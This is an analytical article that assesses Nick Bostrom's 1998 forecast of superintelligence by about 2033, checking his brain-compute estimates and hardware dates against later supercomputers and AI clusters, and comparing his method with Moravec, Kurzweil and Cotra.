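# Bostrom's 1998 Superintelligence Forecast: How It Has Held Up, and Its Place Among Compute-Based Forecasts

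## What did Bostrom predict in 1998, and on what grounds?

Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) outlines a case for expecting superhuman artificial intelligence within the first third of the 21st century, or by about 2033. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later published the book *Superintelligence* (2014), wrote the first version of this short paper in 1997 at the London School of Economics. It appeared in the *International Journal of Futures Studies* in 1998, and he added four postscripts between October 1998 and March 2008. Like other forecasters who start from computing power, Bostrom estimates how much computation the human brain performs, works out when computers will match it, and then considers what else AI would need.

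Bostrom defined "superintelligence" as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and he named social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among them. A machine that outdid every living mathematician but had poor judgement about people would not qualify. The intellect could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, among other things, and Bostrom left open whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they achieve things that no individual could, they are not single intellects and are worse than one person at many ordinary tasks, such as holding a conversation.

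Bostrom argued that computers would match the brain's raw power within the first quarter of the century, that neuroscience would by then have shown how to program them, and that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI. He never added these up to reach 2033, the end of the "first third of the century" in his forecast. But his latest date for the hardware is 2024, and he allowed AI laboratories up to ten more years to get such machines, which comes to 2034. His 2033 limit looks like the late end of his hardware estimate.

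### Hardware: how much, and by when

Bostrom estimated running compute, the speed a finished machine needs to do what a brain does, moment by moment. He measured it in operations per second, or ops; one teraops (Tops) is 10^12 ops. The total computation used to produce the system by learning is usually much larger. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of an image-recognition network that took about a billion times more computation to train than to classify one picture. Bostrom expected his machines to learn, but he did not separately estimate how much computation the learning would take.

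For the upper estimate he multiplied four numbers:

10^11 neurons × 5×10^3 synapses per neuron × 10^2 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5×10^17

Bostrom treated each bit as one operation, which gave 10^17 ops. This is what it would take to simulate every neuron individually, assuming none of the brain's activity is redundant. He thought the true requirement could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together just to make a signal stand out from the noise.

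Bostrom took his lower estimate, 10^14 ops, from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) reached it by scaling up the computing power needed to match the retina. Spread over 10^11 neurons, it allows each one only 1,000 operations a second. Moravec conceded that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, and had in mind very efficient programs that imitate assemblies of about a thousand neurons at a time. Bostrom thought it was fair to judge the whole brain by the retina. Evolution has presumably optimised low-level tasks like edge detection more tightly than abstract thought, so the cortex should have at least as much room for optimisation as the retina does.

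He also admitted that engineers might learn how to replace a thousand neurons with a substitute that needs less computing power only after they had built a complete working brain without such substitutes. This matters a good deal for the early dates, because the saving would then come too late for the first human-level AI, and the computing requirement would stay near the upper figure.

The least reliable factor in the upper estimate is the firing rate. Carlsmith, who reviewed many calculations of this type for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, considers 100 signals a second too high and uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because of the energy required. By one estimate, an average of 1.8 signals a second per neuron in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. With Carlsmith's rates, Bostrom's upper estimate drops to between 2.5×10^14 and 2.5×10^15, not far above Moravec's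 figure, so the predicted hardware dates become earlier. Carlsmith's range, which also allows for learning and for the processing that determines whether each neuron fires, is 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations per second. Both of Bostrom's rounded figures fall within it.

Bostrom considered memory as well as speed. Computers had long come with about one byte of memory for each operation per second. A synapse probably stores about one byte but transmits about 100 signals a second, so he expected any computer fast enough to match the brain to have roughly enough memory too.

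Bostrom used Moore's law to turn these requirements into dates. Gordon Moore had observed in 1965 that the density of components on microchips was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. Bostrom used the term more broadly to mean exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, because he expected future gains to come from sources other than smaller transistors. He used two doubling times, the usual 18 months and the 12 months that the latest data suggested.

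Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which he put at 1.5×10^12 operations per second. This was evidently ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. TOP500's *ASCI Red*, its entry in a twice-yearly supercomputer ranking, lists 1.34×10^12 on a standard test and a theoretical peak of 1.83×10^12. Using either figure instead would shift his dates by less than six months.

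The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by 1.5×10^12. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait in years:

| Target (ops) | Doublings | Date at 12 months each | Date at 18 months each | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.06 | early 2004 | early 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10^17 (rounded) | 16.02 | about the start of 2014 | about the start of 2022 | none |
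| 2.5×10^17 (unrounded) | 17.35 | spring 2015 | about the start of 2024 | 2015 and 2024 |

Bostrom's upper dates, 2015 and 2024, fit the unrounded product and can't be reproduced from the printed figure, so he seems to have calculated with 2.5×10^17 and printed 10^17. His 2008 date is about a year later than the arithmetic gives. Neither slip affects the argument.

All of these dates refer to the best supercomputer in the world. Bostrom did not expect AI researchers to get time on it, and thought they might wait up to another decade for comparable machines, depending on funding. Moravec made the same point, arguing that it made little sense to tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one human when millions of humans are available.

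### Software: learning from the brain

Machine intelligence requires software as well as fast hardware, and by 1997 AI researchers had repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised. Bostrom blamed the hardware. He argued that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s were stuck with machines of about 10^6 ops, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect, and that they got roughly insect-level results. He quoted Moravec's explanation of why the machines' power had stagnated for so long: computers kept getting cheaper, but research budgets shrank just as fast, from ten-million-dollar supercomputers in the mid-1960s to ten-thousand-dollar workstations in the late 1980s. If that is right, the early failures are weak evidence about what AI can achieve with adequate hardware, and Bostrom needed a separate argument to show that adequate hardware would be enough.

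Bostrom saw the most promise in what he called the bottom-up approach, which meant building a network that learns somewhat as a brain does and letting it learn from experience and human teachers, like a child. He contrasted this with CYC, a large database of facts and rules that a team had been typing in for over a decade. In the December 1997 version, Bostrom (1997) wrote that if CYC were the only way forward, it would not be absurd to believe that human-level AI would never happen.

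The bottom-up approach needs sensory input, learning rules and a suitable initial structure for the network. The input was easy to provide because cameras, microphones and robot limbs already existed.

Backpropagation, the usual way of training artificial neural networks, was the obvious candidate for a learning rule. Whittington and Bogacz (2019) describe how it works in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*. The network makes a prediction from an example, and the algorithm compares it with the correct answer. The algorithm then works backwards from the output to calculate each neuron's error, which is how that neuron's activity should change to bring the prediction closer to the correct answer. It adjusts each connection in proportion to the sending neuron's activity multiplied by the receiving neuron's error, and the network's mistakes shrink over many examples.

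Bostrom doubted that backpropagation could lead to human-level AI. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but that training time grew dramatically with size. It also required someone to supply the right answer for every output neuron, which rarely happens in the real world, and it was biologically unrealistic. Most neuroscientists agreed with him on the biology. A real synapse changes in response to local signals, whereas backpropagation relies on information from all the neurons further along. Whittington and Bogacz call the view that the brain could not implement backpropagation a dogma about thirty years old. They reviewed newer models that get around the problem, but researchers still disagree about it. Bostrom's worry about scale has aged much worse. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron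 microcircuits*, call backpropagation the state of the art for training artificial networks.

Bostrom preferred Hebbian learning, in which the change to a connection depends only on the activity of the two neurons it joins. He conceded that nobody had shown how this rule alone could produce everything people learn, and supposed that the brain supplements it with learning from reward and perhaps with other rules. But he guessed that there were only a few rules in total, maybe two or three, and that scientists were not far from knowing them.

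Bostrom was more worried about the brain's initial structure. If each human ability depends on its own intricate inborn circuitry, built up over millions of years of evolution, then copying the brain would require copying all that circuitry. Bostrom thought the evidence was against this. Young brains can often compensate for damage to sizeable parts of the cortex, and people blind from an early age use their visual cortex when reading Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and even across species. The cortical growth that set humans apart from other apes took a relatively short time, which he argued was too short for evolution to have encoded much specific content. Whales and dolphins have bigger cortices than humans but no comparable language. Bostrom suggested that changes in a few basic parameters could explain this difference, without elaborate circuitry unique to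 humans.

His most striking example was an experiment by Sur and colleagues in 1988, which redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the auditory pathway. The auditory cortex became sensitive to visual features. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) accept this finding but dispute the usual interpretation. In later tests the ferrets relied on the rewired region to detect light, but detecting a signal is a generic task, and the tests did not show that the region contributed anything more specifically visual to behaviour. Makin and Krakauer conclude that the cortex is never free to take on arbitrary new functions, even early in life. This is a real problem for Bostrom's picture of a flexible, general-purpose cortex, but I think it is less of a problem for his conclusion than the title of their review suggests. The original experimenters explained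 their result by proposing that the primary sensory areas all perform similar operations on whatever input they receive, and the bottom-up approach needs roughly that, a few general mechanisms repeated across the cortex.

Bostrom offered "a wild guess" that neuroscience would take about fifteen years, until 2012, to work out the remaining basic principles of the brain. He meant enough to build something that works along the same lines, not a full understanding. In support he noted that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier, and that better scanners, electrodes and computers were on the way. These are reasons to expect progress, but not to choose 2012 over 2030. The forecast depends as much on this software date as on the hardware dates, but only the hardware dates come from a calculation that a reader can redo and whose inputs they can dispute.

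### From human level to superintelligence

Bostrom expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to be quick. Human-level AIs would help build better AIs, which would help build even better ones. Faster chips would help even if the software stayed the same, since an AI would think twice as fast on hardware that was twice as fast. Once one AI had mastered a field, others could load its program or connection strengths and perform equally well without repeating the training. He also expected investment to rise sharply, because each further improvement would be worth much more once AI reached human level.

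Faster chips alone lead to what Bostrom called "weak superintelligence", an intellect with roughly human abilities that runs much faster. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and his argument for reaching that level depended on AIs being good at improving AI. He said none of this would take long, but gave no figure.

Bostrom was confident that people would continue developing AI up to human level. He expected each step to bring benefits, such as better medicines, relief from dull or dangerous work, entertainment and military advantage, and he saw no natural point at which opponents could stop it. He thought serious political resistance was conceivable near human level, because superintelligence might threaten the survival of the human species. He wrote that it was contentious whether designers could guarantee that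 a superintelligence would not harm people, but he thought development would probably continue even without such a guarantee. He reasoned that some people would not mind machines gradually displacing humans, and that profit, curiosity, ideology and desire for the benefits of superintelligence might prevent people from agreeing on a ban and enforcing it.

### The hedges

Bostrom wrote that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years, or after about 2012. Growth might well continue, but the past trend would no longer be a reason to expect it. Forecasters would have to look at what was physically feasible, which shows what people could build but not when they will. He expected existing silicon technology to reach its physical limit in about 2007 and listed possible successors. He also noted that spending on chip research would have to level off at some point.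 In his own table, the dates for 10^14 ops fall within the fifteen-year limit, but for the upper estimate he gave 2015 and 2024, which required extrapolating further than he thought the trend could be trusted.

Bostrom added his biggest qualification in a postscript in March 2008. He explained that he had chosen the words "the case for" deliberately, and that someone could also outline a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

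The 1998 argument is easier to judge than the probability Bostrom gave in 2008. Anyone can compare the argument's premises about chips, brains, learning methods and human motives with what happened. The 2008 estimate, a probability of "less than 50%" that superintelligence would be developed by 2033, is much harder to test because it covers 45% and 5% alike. Neither the arrival of superintelligence in 2032 nor its absence in 2034 would settle whether the estimate was well chosen.

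## Which of his expectations have come true by December 2026?

Bostrom's predicted dates for hardware have held up well, but his preferred approach to developing the software has not. Superintelligence has not yet arrived, and about seven years of his forecast window remain.

| Expectation | Date Bostrom gave | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best supercomputer passes 10^14 ops | 2004 to 2008 | June 2005 |
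| Best supercomputer passes 10^17 ops (2.5×10^17 unrounded) | 2015 to 2024 | June 2018 (June 2020) |
| AI laboratories get comparable machines | Up to ten years later | Yes, and they now own faster ones |
| Neuroscience supplies the brain's basic principles | 2012, as a guess | No, and AI advanced without them |
| Machines learn, instead of relying on typed-in knowledge | None | Yes, but by backpropagation |
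| AIs help to build better AIs | Once AI reaches human level | Started earlier than that |
| Superintelligence | By about 2033 | Not yet |

### Supercomputers

IBM's Blue Gene/L, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, passed the lower estimate early in Bostrom's range. It ran at 1.37×10^14 operations a second in June 2005, according to that month's TOP500 *Highlights* (2005). By November it had doubled in size and reached 2.81×10^14, and TOP500 still listed it as the only machine ever to pass 10^14. Bostrom recorded the milestone in his October 2005 postscript. Five years earlier, he had written that hardware seemed to be ahead of schedule because IBM was planning a Blue Gene machine that would exceed 10^15 operations a second around 2005. That was a little too hopeful, since Blue Gene/L reached just over a quarter of that speed.

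The top supercomputer took much longer to reach the upper estimate of 10^17 operations per second. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first to pass it, reaching 1.22×10^17 in June 2018 (TOP500, 2018); the previous leader had reached 9.3×10^16. Japan's Fugaku passed the unrounded estimate of 2.5×10^17 two years later, at 4.16×10^17 (TOP500, 2020). Both dates are close to the middle of the range implied by Bostrom's two doubling times. From his 1997 starting figure to Fugaku, the top machine's speed doubled about every 15 months.

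Growth has slowed a lot since then. The leader in November 2026 was LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen that runs at 2.2×10^18 operations per second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is about five times Fugaku's speed after six years, or one doubling every 30 months. The same list had 27 new machines, a record low. The combined speed of all the listed machines began to slow sooner, and in 2018 TOP500 was already describing its growth as well below the trend up to 2013. The slowdown supports Bostrom's decision not to rely on Moore's law beyond about 2012.

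TOP500 and Bostrom count somewhat different operations. TOP500 ranks machines by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large, dense system of linear equations, though its page *The Linpack Benchmark* warns that no single number can reflect a machine's overall performance. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the operations counted are additions and multiplications of 64-bit numbers. One of Bostrom's ops is a single bit of a signal crossing a synapse. A simulated brain with 5-bit signals would have little use for 64-bit arithmetic, so in this respect Linpack understates what the machines can do. Fugaku's peak speed was already above 10^18 at lower precision.

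Linpack is also unusually easy to run fast. LineShine reaches about 80% of its theoretical peak on it, according to TOP500 (2026). LineShine also has the world's best score on HPCG, a companion test that requires much more movement of data, but that score is only 2.2×10^16, a hundredth of its Linpack speed. A simulated brain would need to pass a great many signals between scattered neurons, and if HPCG is the better guide to that kind of work, no ranked supercomputer has reached 10^17 yet. Bostrom's dates still count as correct, because his starting figure for 1997 was the same kind of number as the later ones, but it is much less certain that the machines that met them could have done a brain's work.

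### AI laboratories and their budgets

Bostrom expected AI researchers to lag up to ten years behind the best supercomputers. Rahman notes in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* that Google trained a network on 800 GPUs, the graphics chips on which most AI now runs, in 2016. To reach Moravec's figure for a whole brain, 10^14 operations a second, each chip needed to perform only about 10^11, and GPUs were far faster than that by then. In 2024 Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, which is common in AI work. Each chip therefore had ten times Moravec's figure, and the whole cluster had about 65 times Bostrom's unrounded upper estimate.

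The laboratories then overtook the supercomputer centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 machines that came into use between 2019 and 2025. The fastest for AI in 2019 was Summit, a government machine. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which runs at 2×10^20 operations a second, over 50 times Summit's speed. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from 40% to 80% over the period. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimates in its regularly updated *Trends in AI* that Colossus's successor, Colossus 2, is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. That is about 6,000 times Bostrom's upper estimate.

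The TOP500 ranking therefore no longer shows who has the best hardware for AI. Experts made this point to Reuters in June, in a story that The Express Tribune (2026) carried. LineShine came only fourth on a test that more closely resembles AI work. Bostrom had said that researchers might get their machines sooner if funding agencies came to appreciate what AI could do, but companies appreciated it before the agencies did.

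Most of the recent growth came from higher spending. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading AI machines became 2.5 times faster each year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Faster chips also cost more, and total hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth and cheaper computation for about 30%.

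The figures for training individual AI systems are similar. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost 3.5-fold. In a separate breakdown, it estimates that developers increased the number of chips 1.69-fold a year, the length of training 1.53-fold and the speed of the chips 1.41-fold. Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the combined growth.

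Bostrom defined Moore's law as growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. A 1.3-fold annual improvement means a doubling every two and a half years, much slower than his 12 to 18 months. Epoch AI estimates faster growth since 2023, with a doubling every 1.7 years. It found that performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

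Over the full period, his assumption looks much better. Bostrom mentioned a machine that the US government had ordered for $94 million, capable of 3×10^12 operations a second. Colossus cost about $7 billion, and at the same rate $94 million would have bought about 2.7×10^18 operations a second in 2025. This is a 900,000-fold improvement in 27 years, or a doubling every 16 or 17 months, even before correcting for inflation. The switch from 64-bit to 16-bit arithmetic makes the improvement look larger, though a brain simulation could probably use 16-bit arithmetic too. By these figures, a laboratory with a 1997 supercomputer budget could have bought Bostrom's upper estimate several times over by 2025. The spending boom gave laboratories far more computing power than that.

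Laboratories have had brain-level hardware for years, but getting it did not immediately give them human-level AI. One reason is that training a system takes far more computation than running it.

### Backpropagation instead of neuroscience

Neuroscientists missed Bostrom's 2012 date, and in 2026 they were still proposing new accounts of how the cortex might correct its errors. Meanwhile, AI developers applied backpropagation, the method Bostrom had doubted, to much larger networks. According to Epoch AI, developers found that deep learning (training many-layered networks in this way) gave good results as they scaled it up, and they then moved to ever larger clusters of GPUs.

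Bostrom wrote that backpropagation "doesn't scale well", and training did become very expensive. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. His mistake was to treat the expense as a reason to look for another method. Companies kept paying for more computation because the results kept improving.

Language models also avoid his worry about who would supply the right answers. They learn by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in existing text, which already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. Developers later added training by reward, at first on school mathematics and simple coding problems, where a computer can check the result. This combination is fairly close to Bostrom's guess that the brain needs only two or three learning rules, one of them based on reward, although both kinds of training adjust the models'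 connections by backpropagation.

Bostrom's expectation that intelligence would not need elaborate inborn circuitry also looks right, at least for machines. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve machine translation but also worked well for predicting text and generating images. He also describes a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial examples, which is ordinary machine-learning work that required no theory of the brain.

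Bostrom deserves credit for rejecting CYC, the database of hand-typed facts and rules, in favor of learning, although he chose the wrong learning algorithm. In 1997 it was far from obvious that learning would prevail so completely. He was also right that AIs could share what they learn by copying connection strengths. A developer trains a language model once, and every copy starts with all of its abilities.

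The most literal version of the brain-copying approach has not produced a leading AI system. In 2005 Bostrom was interested in Blue Brain, a project by IBM and the Swiss university EPFL to simulate a column of 10,000 cortical neurons in detail, and later a whole brain. He calculated that simulating a whole brain in that detail would require about 2×10^19 ops. The Colossus supercomputer has a nominal speed ten times that, but xAI built it to train language models.

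### The systems of late 2026 against his definition

In mathematics, AI may be nearing the level that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires in practically every field. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is hard to deny that the proof involved scientific creativity, one of the three abilities he named.

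AI does less well at ordinary professional work. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often reviewers judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Matching a competent professional is a much lower standard than Bostrom's, yet one of the strongest public models still fails to meet it on most projects. Patel says OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor", and considers current AIs worse than humans at almost everything.

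AI is still far from meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. General wisdom and social skills are harder to measure, and mathematical proofs and freelance projects provide little evidence of either. But the gap is closing fast. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

Bostrom did not anticipate how uneven the progress would be. He described AI reaching human level and then moving beyond it, as if ability were a single quantity. But AI has beaten the best mathematicians to famous results and still does many jobs worse than a competent freelancer. Patel thinks this is because AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. He thinks this is also true of AI research, so he expects superintelligence by 2030 despite his low opinion of current systems.

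### AI helping to build AI

AI seems to have begun speeding up AI research before reaching human level, earlier than Bostrom expected. METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal data from Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR would not be surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

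This is the best evidence so far for Bostrom's feedback loop, but outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The estimate also covers only one company and well-specified tasks, where AI is strongest. A doubled rate of progress is well short of what Bostrom had in mind. His argument requires each generation of AI to speed up the next by enough to keep the process going, and one measurement of the current pace is not enough to tell whether that will happen.

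### Forecasts for the years to 2033

The METR estimate strongly influenced Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI development at the AI Futures Project, a research group. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such AI would be close to Bostrom's superintelligence, although he required an intellect *much* smarter than the best humans.

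They reached the 2027 date by several methods. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they restricted it to scenarios in which AI is already speeding up progress 1.7-fold, a figure they took from METR's report. Before that report came out, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

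The size of this revision is a reason for caution. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave the three authors' August forecasts for an easier milestone, AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their median dates were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Less than three months later, all three expected the harder milestone in 2027. The biggest single influence on the new forecast was a report whose most informative evidence is not public. They published the forecast in a hurry and admitted that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were unlikely to change the main conclusions.

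Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 in a November conversation. Erdil put it at about 20%, and Kokotajlo at over 50%. By an intelligence explosion, they meant rapid AI-driven progress that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, after Bostrom's window, but full automation is a different target because an AI could outthink every expert long before machines took over all human work.

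Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AIs can keep speeding up AI progress through better software alone. In what researchers call a software-only singularity, AIs find more and more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data. Each improvement makes them better at finding the next, until they have made perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil does not think there is enough evidence to be confident that this will happen. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress will probably accelerate a lot afterwards. Even Erdil's 20% is a high probability for such a drastic change within about two years, and his probability for the whole period to 2033 must be at least as high.

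In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will adapt more slowly and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. They may well be right, but Bostrom forecast when superintelligence will exist, not how soon it will change the economy. The "growing chasm" they see between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones is more relevant to his forecast. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. If the chasm persists, AI could automate much of AI research and still lack the wisdom and social skills that Bostrom's definition requires. The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index suggests that AI is getting better at messier work too, though from a much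 lower level.

"It's all happening now," Bostrom told *The London Standard* in a 2025 interview, quoted in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025). He said he was impressed by the speed of recent developments and that the world seemed to be on track towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as intelligent as humans. In those remarks he gave no date for it, and no new probability to replace his 2008 estimate of "less than 50%" for superintelligence by 2033.

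## How does his method compare with those of Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra?

Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Bostrom all estimated how fast a computer must be to do a brain's work, then extrapolated the growth in computing power to predict when such machines would exist. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead estimated how much computation it would take to train a system that could do the same work. That quantity is far larger, and she used it to arrive at a median date of around 2050. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended her model in 2023 to include the use of AI in AI research.

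Their dates are hard to compare because they forecast different things. Moravec's dates are for hardware. Cotra's are for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI could arrive before or after the superintelligence Bostrom forecast.

| Forecaster | Brain-level hardware | Human-level AI | Transformative AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
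| Moravec, 1988 | Before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 | None | None | None |
| Moravec, 1998 | 2020s, in cheap machines | None | None | None |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 2004 to 2024, best supercomputer | None | None | By about 2033 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | About 2010 for a supercomputer, about 2020 for $1,000 | 2029 | None | 2045 (the "Singularity") |
| Cotra, 2020 | None | None | 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052, almost 80% by 2100 | None |
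| Cotra, 2022 | None | None | Median of 2040 | None |
| Davidson, 2023 | None | Median of 2043 | None | Within a year of human-level AI |

### Moravec and the thousand-dollar brain

Moravec used robot vision to convert nerve tissue into computing power. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one signals an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten such images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes:

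10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The retina's processing is equivalent to 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the estimate for the whole brain is 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 ops.

The weak step in Moravec's estimate is the last one, where he scales up from the retina to the brain by volume. By his own figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by neuron count would have given 10^12 ops, a hundredth of his estimate. At Bostrom's doubling times, that would bring the hardware dates forward by seven to ten years. Volume is probably the better guide, since neurons in the brain tend to have many more connections than those in the retina.

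Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's special-purpose chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. That would make the two evenly matched, and they nearly were. But Moravec had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, so the check shows little more than that his estimate is possible.

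In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take 10 teraops. He predicted that a $10 million machine would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 machine by 2030. Ten years later he had raised his estimate tenfold but still expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s, because computers were improving faster. By his account, their capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s.

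Moravec and Bostrom therefore agreed on the lower estimate of 10^14 ops and on how fast computers were improving, but their dates are about twenty years apart. Bostrom gave dates for the best computer in the world, whereas Moravec asked when a machine would be cheaper than the human it imitated, and suggested a price of about $1,000. Cutting the price from $20 million for a supercomputer to $1,000 is a 20,000-fold drop, which requires a little over 14 doublings, or 14 to 21 years at Bostrom's rates. Added to Bostrom's 2004 to 2008, this gives 2018 to 2029, close to Moravec's forecast.

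Moravec was wrong about who would pay for a $20 million machine, because he assumed it would yield only one artificial human. Yet in the same paper he described large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer in a robot, that would learn from huge sets of examples and copy the results into any number of robots. A company that can sell millions of copies has good reason to buy the expensive machine first, and AI laboratories have done so.

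His hardware forecast has done better. At the price xAI paid for its Colossus supercomputer, $1,000 bought about 3×10^13 operations a second in 2025. That already exceeds his 1988 target for 2030. Reaching his 1998 target would take another 3.5-fold improvement, which should happen before 2030 at recent rates of progress.

### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil calculated the brain's speed much as Bostrom did for his upper estimate. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he multiplied:

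10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2×10^16

Bostrom's unrounded figure is 12.5 times higher than Kurzweil's earlier estimate, because Bostrom assumed five times as many connections, half the rate and five bits per signal. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil settled on 10^16.

Kurzweil was more confident in the trend than Bostrom, who distrusted Moore's law beyond about 2012. Kurzweil argued that computing had grown exponentially through a series of different technologies, from electromechanical calculators to microchips, and that the growth was itself speeding up. He called this the law of accelerating returns. He therefore expected a supercomputer to match the brain's computing power by about 2010, and a $1,000 machine to do so by about 2020. Like Bostrom, he expected neuroscience to help supply the software. He predicted that by 2029 a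 machine would pass the Turing test, in which it must convince judges in conversation that it is human.

Kurzweil's best-known date is 2045, for the Singularity. He expected that by then the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. This is far beyond Bostrom's threshold, so the 16 years between Kurzweil's two dates do not mean that he expected a slow transition from human-level AI to superintelligence.

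Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, he and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted in about 2000 that artificial general intelligence would arrive in the late 2020s. Their forecast looked extreme for a long time but is now ordinary. Kurzweil's hardware prediction was much worse. At Colossus's price, $1,000 in 2025 bought roughly a 700th of the computing power he had expected it to buy by 2020. If human-level AI does arrive by 2029, it will be because companies spent billions of dollars on it, rather than because brain-level computers became as cheap as he predicted.

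### Cotra's change from running to training

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) starts from how developers build AI now, by training very large neural networks. She measures the amount of computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a measure of speed.

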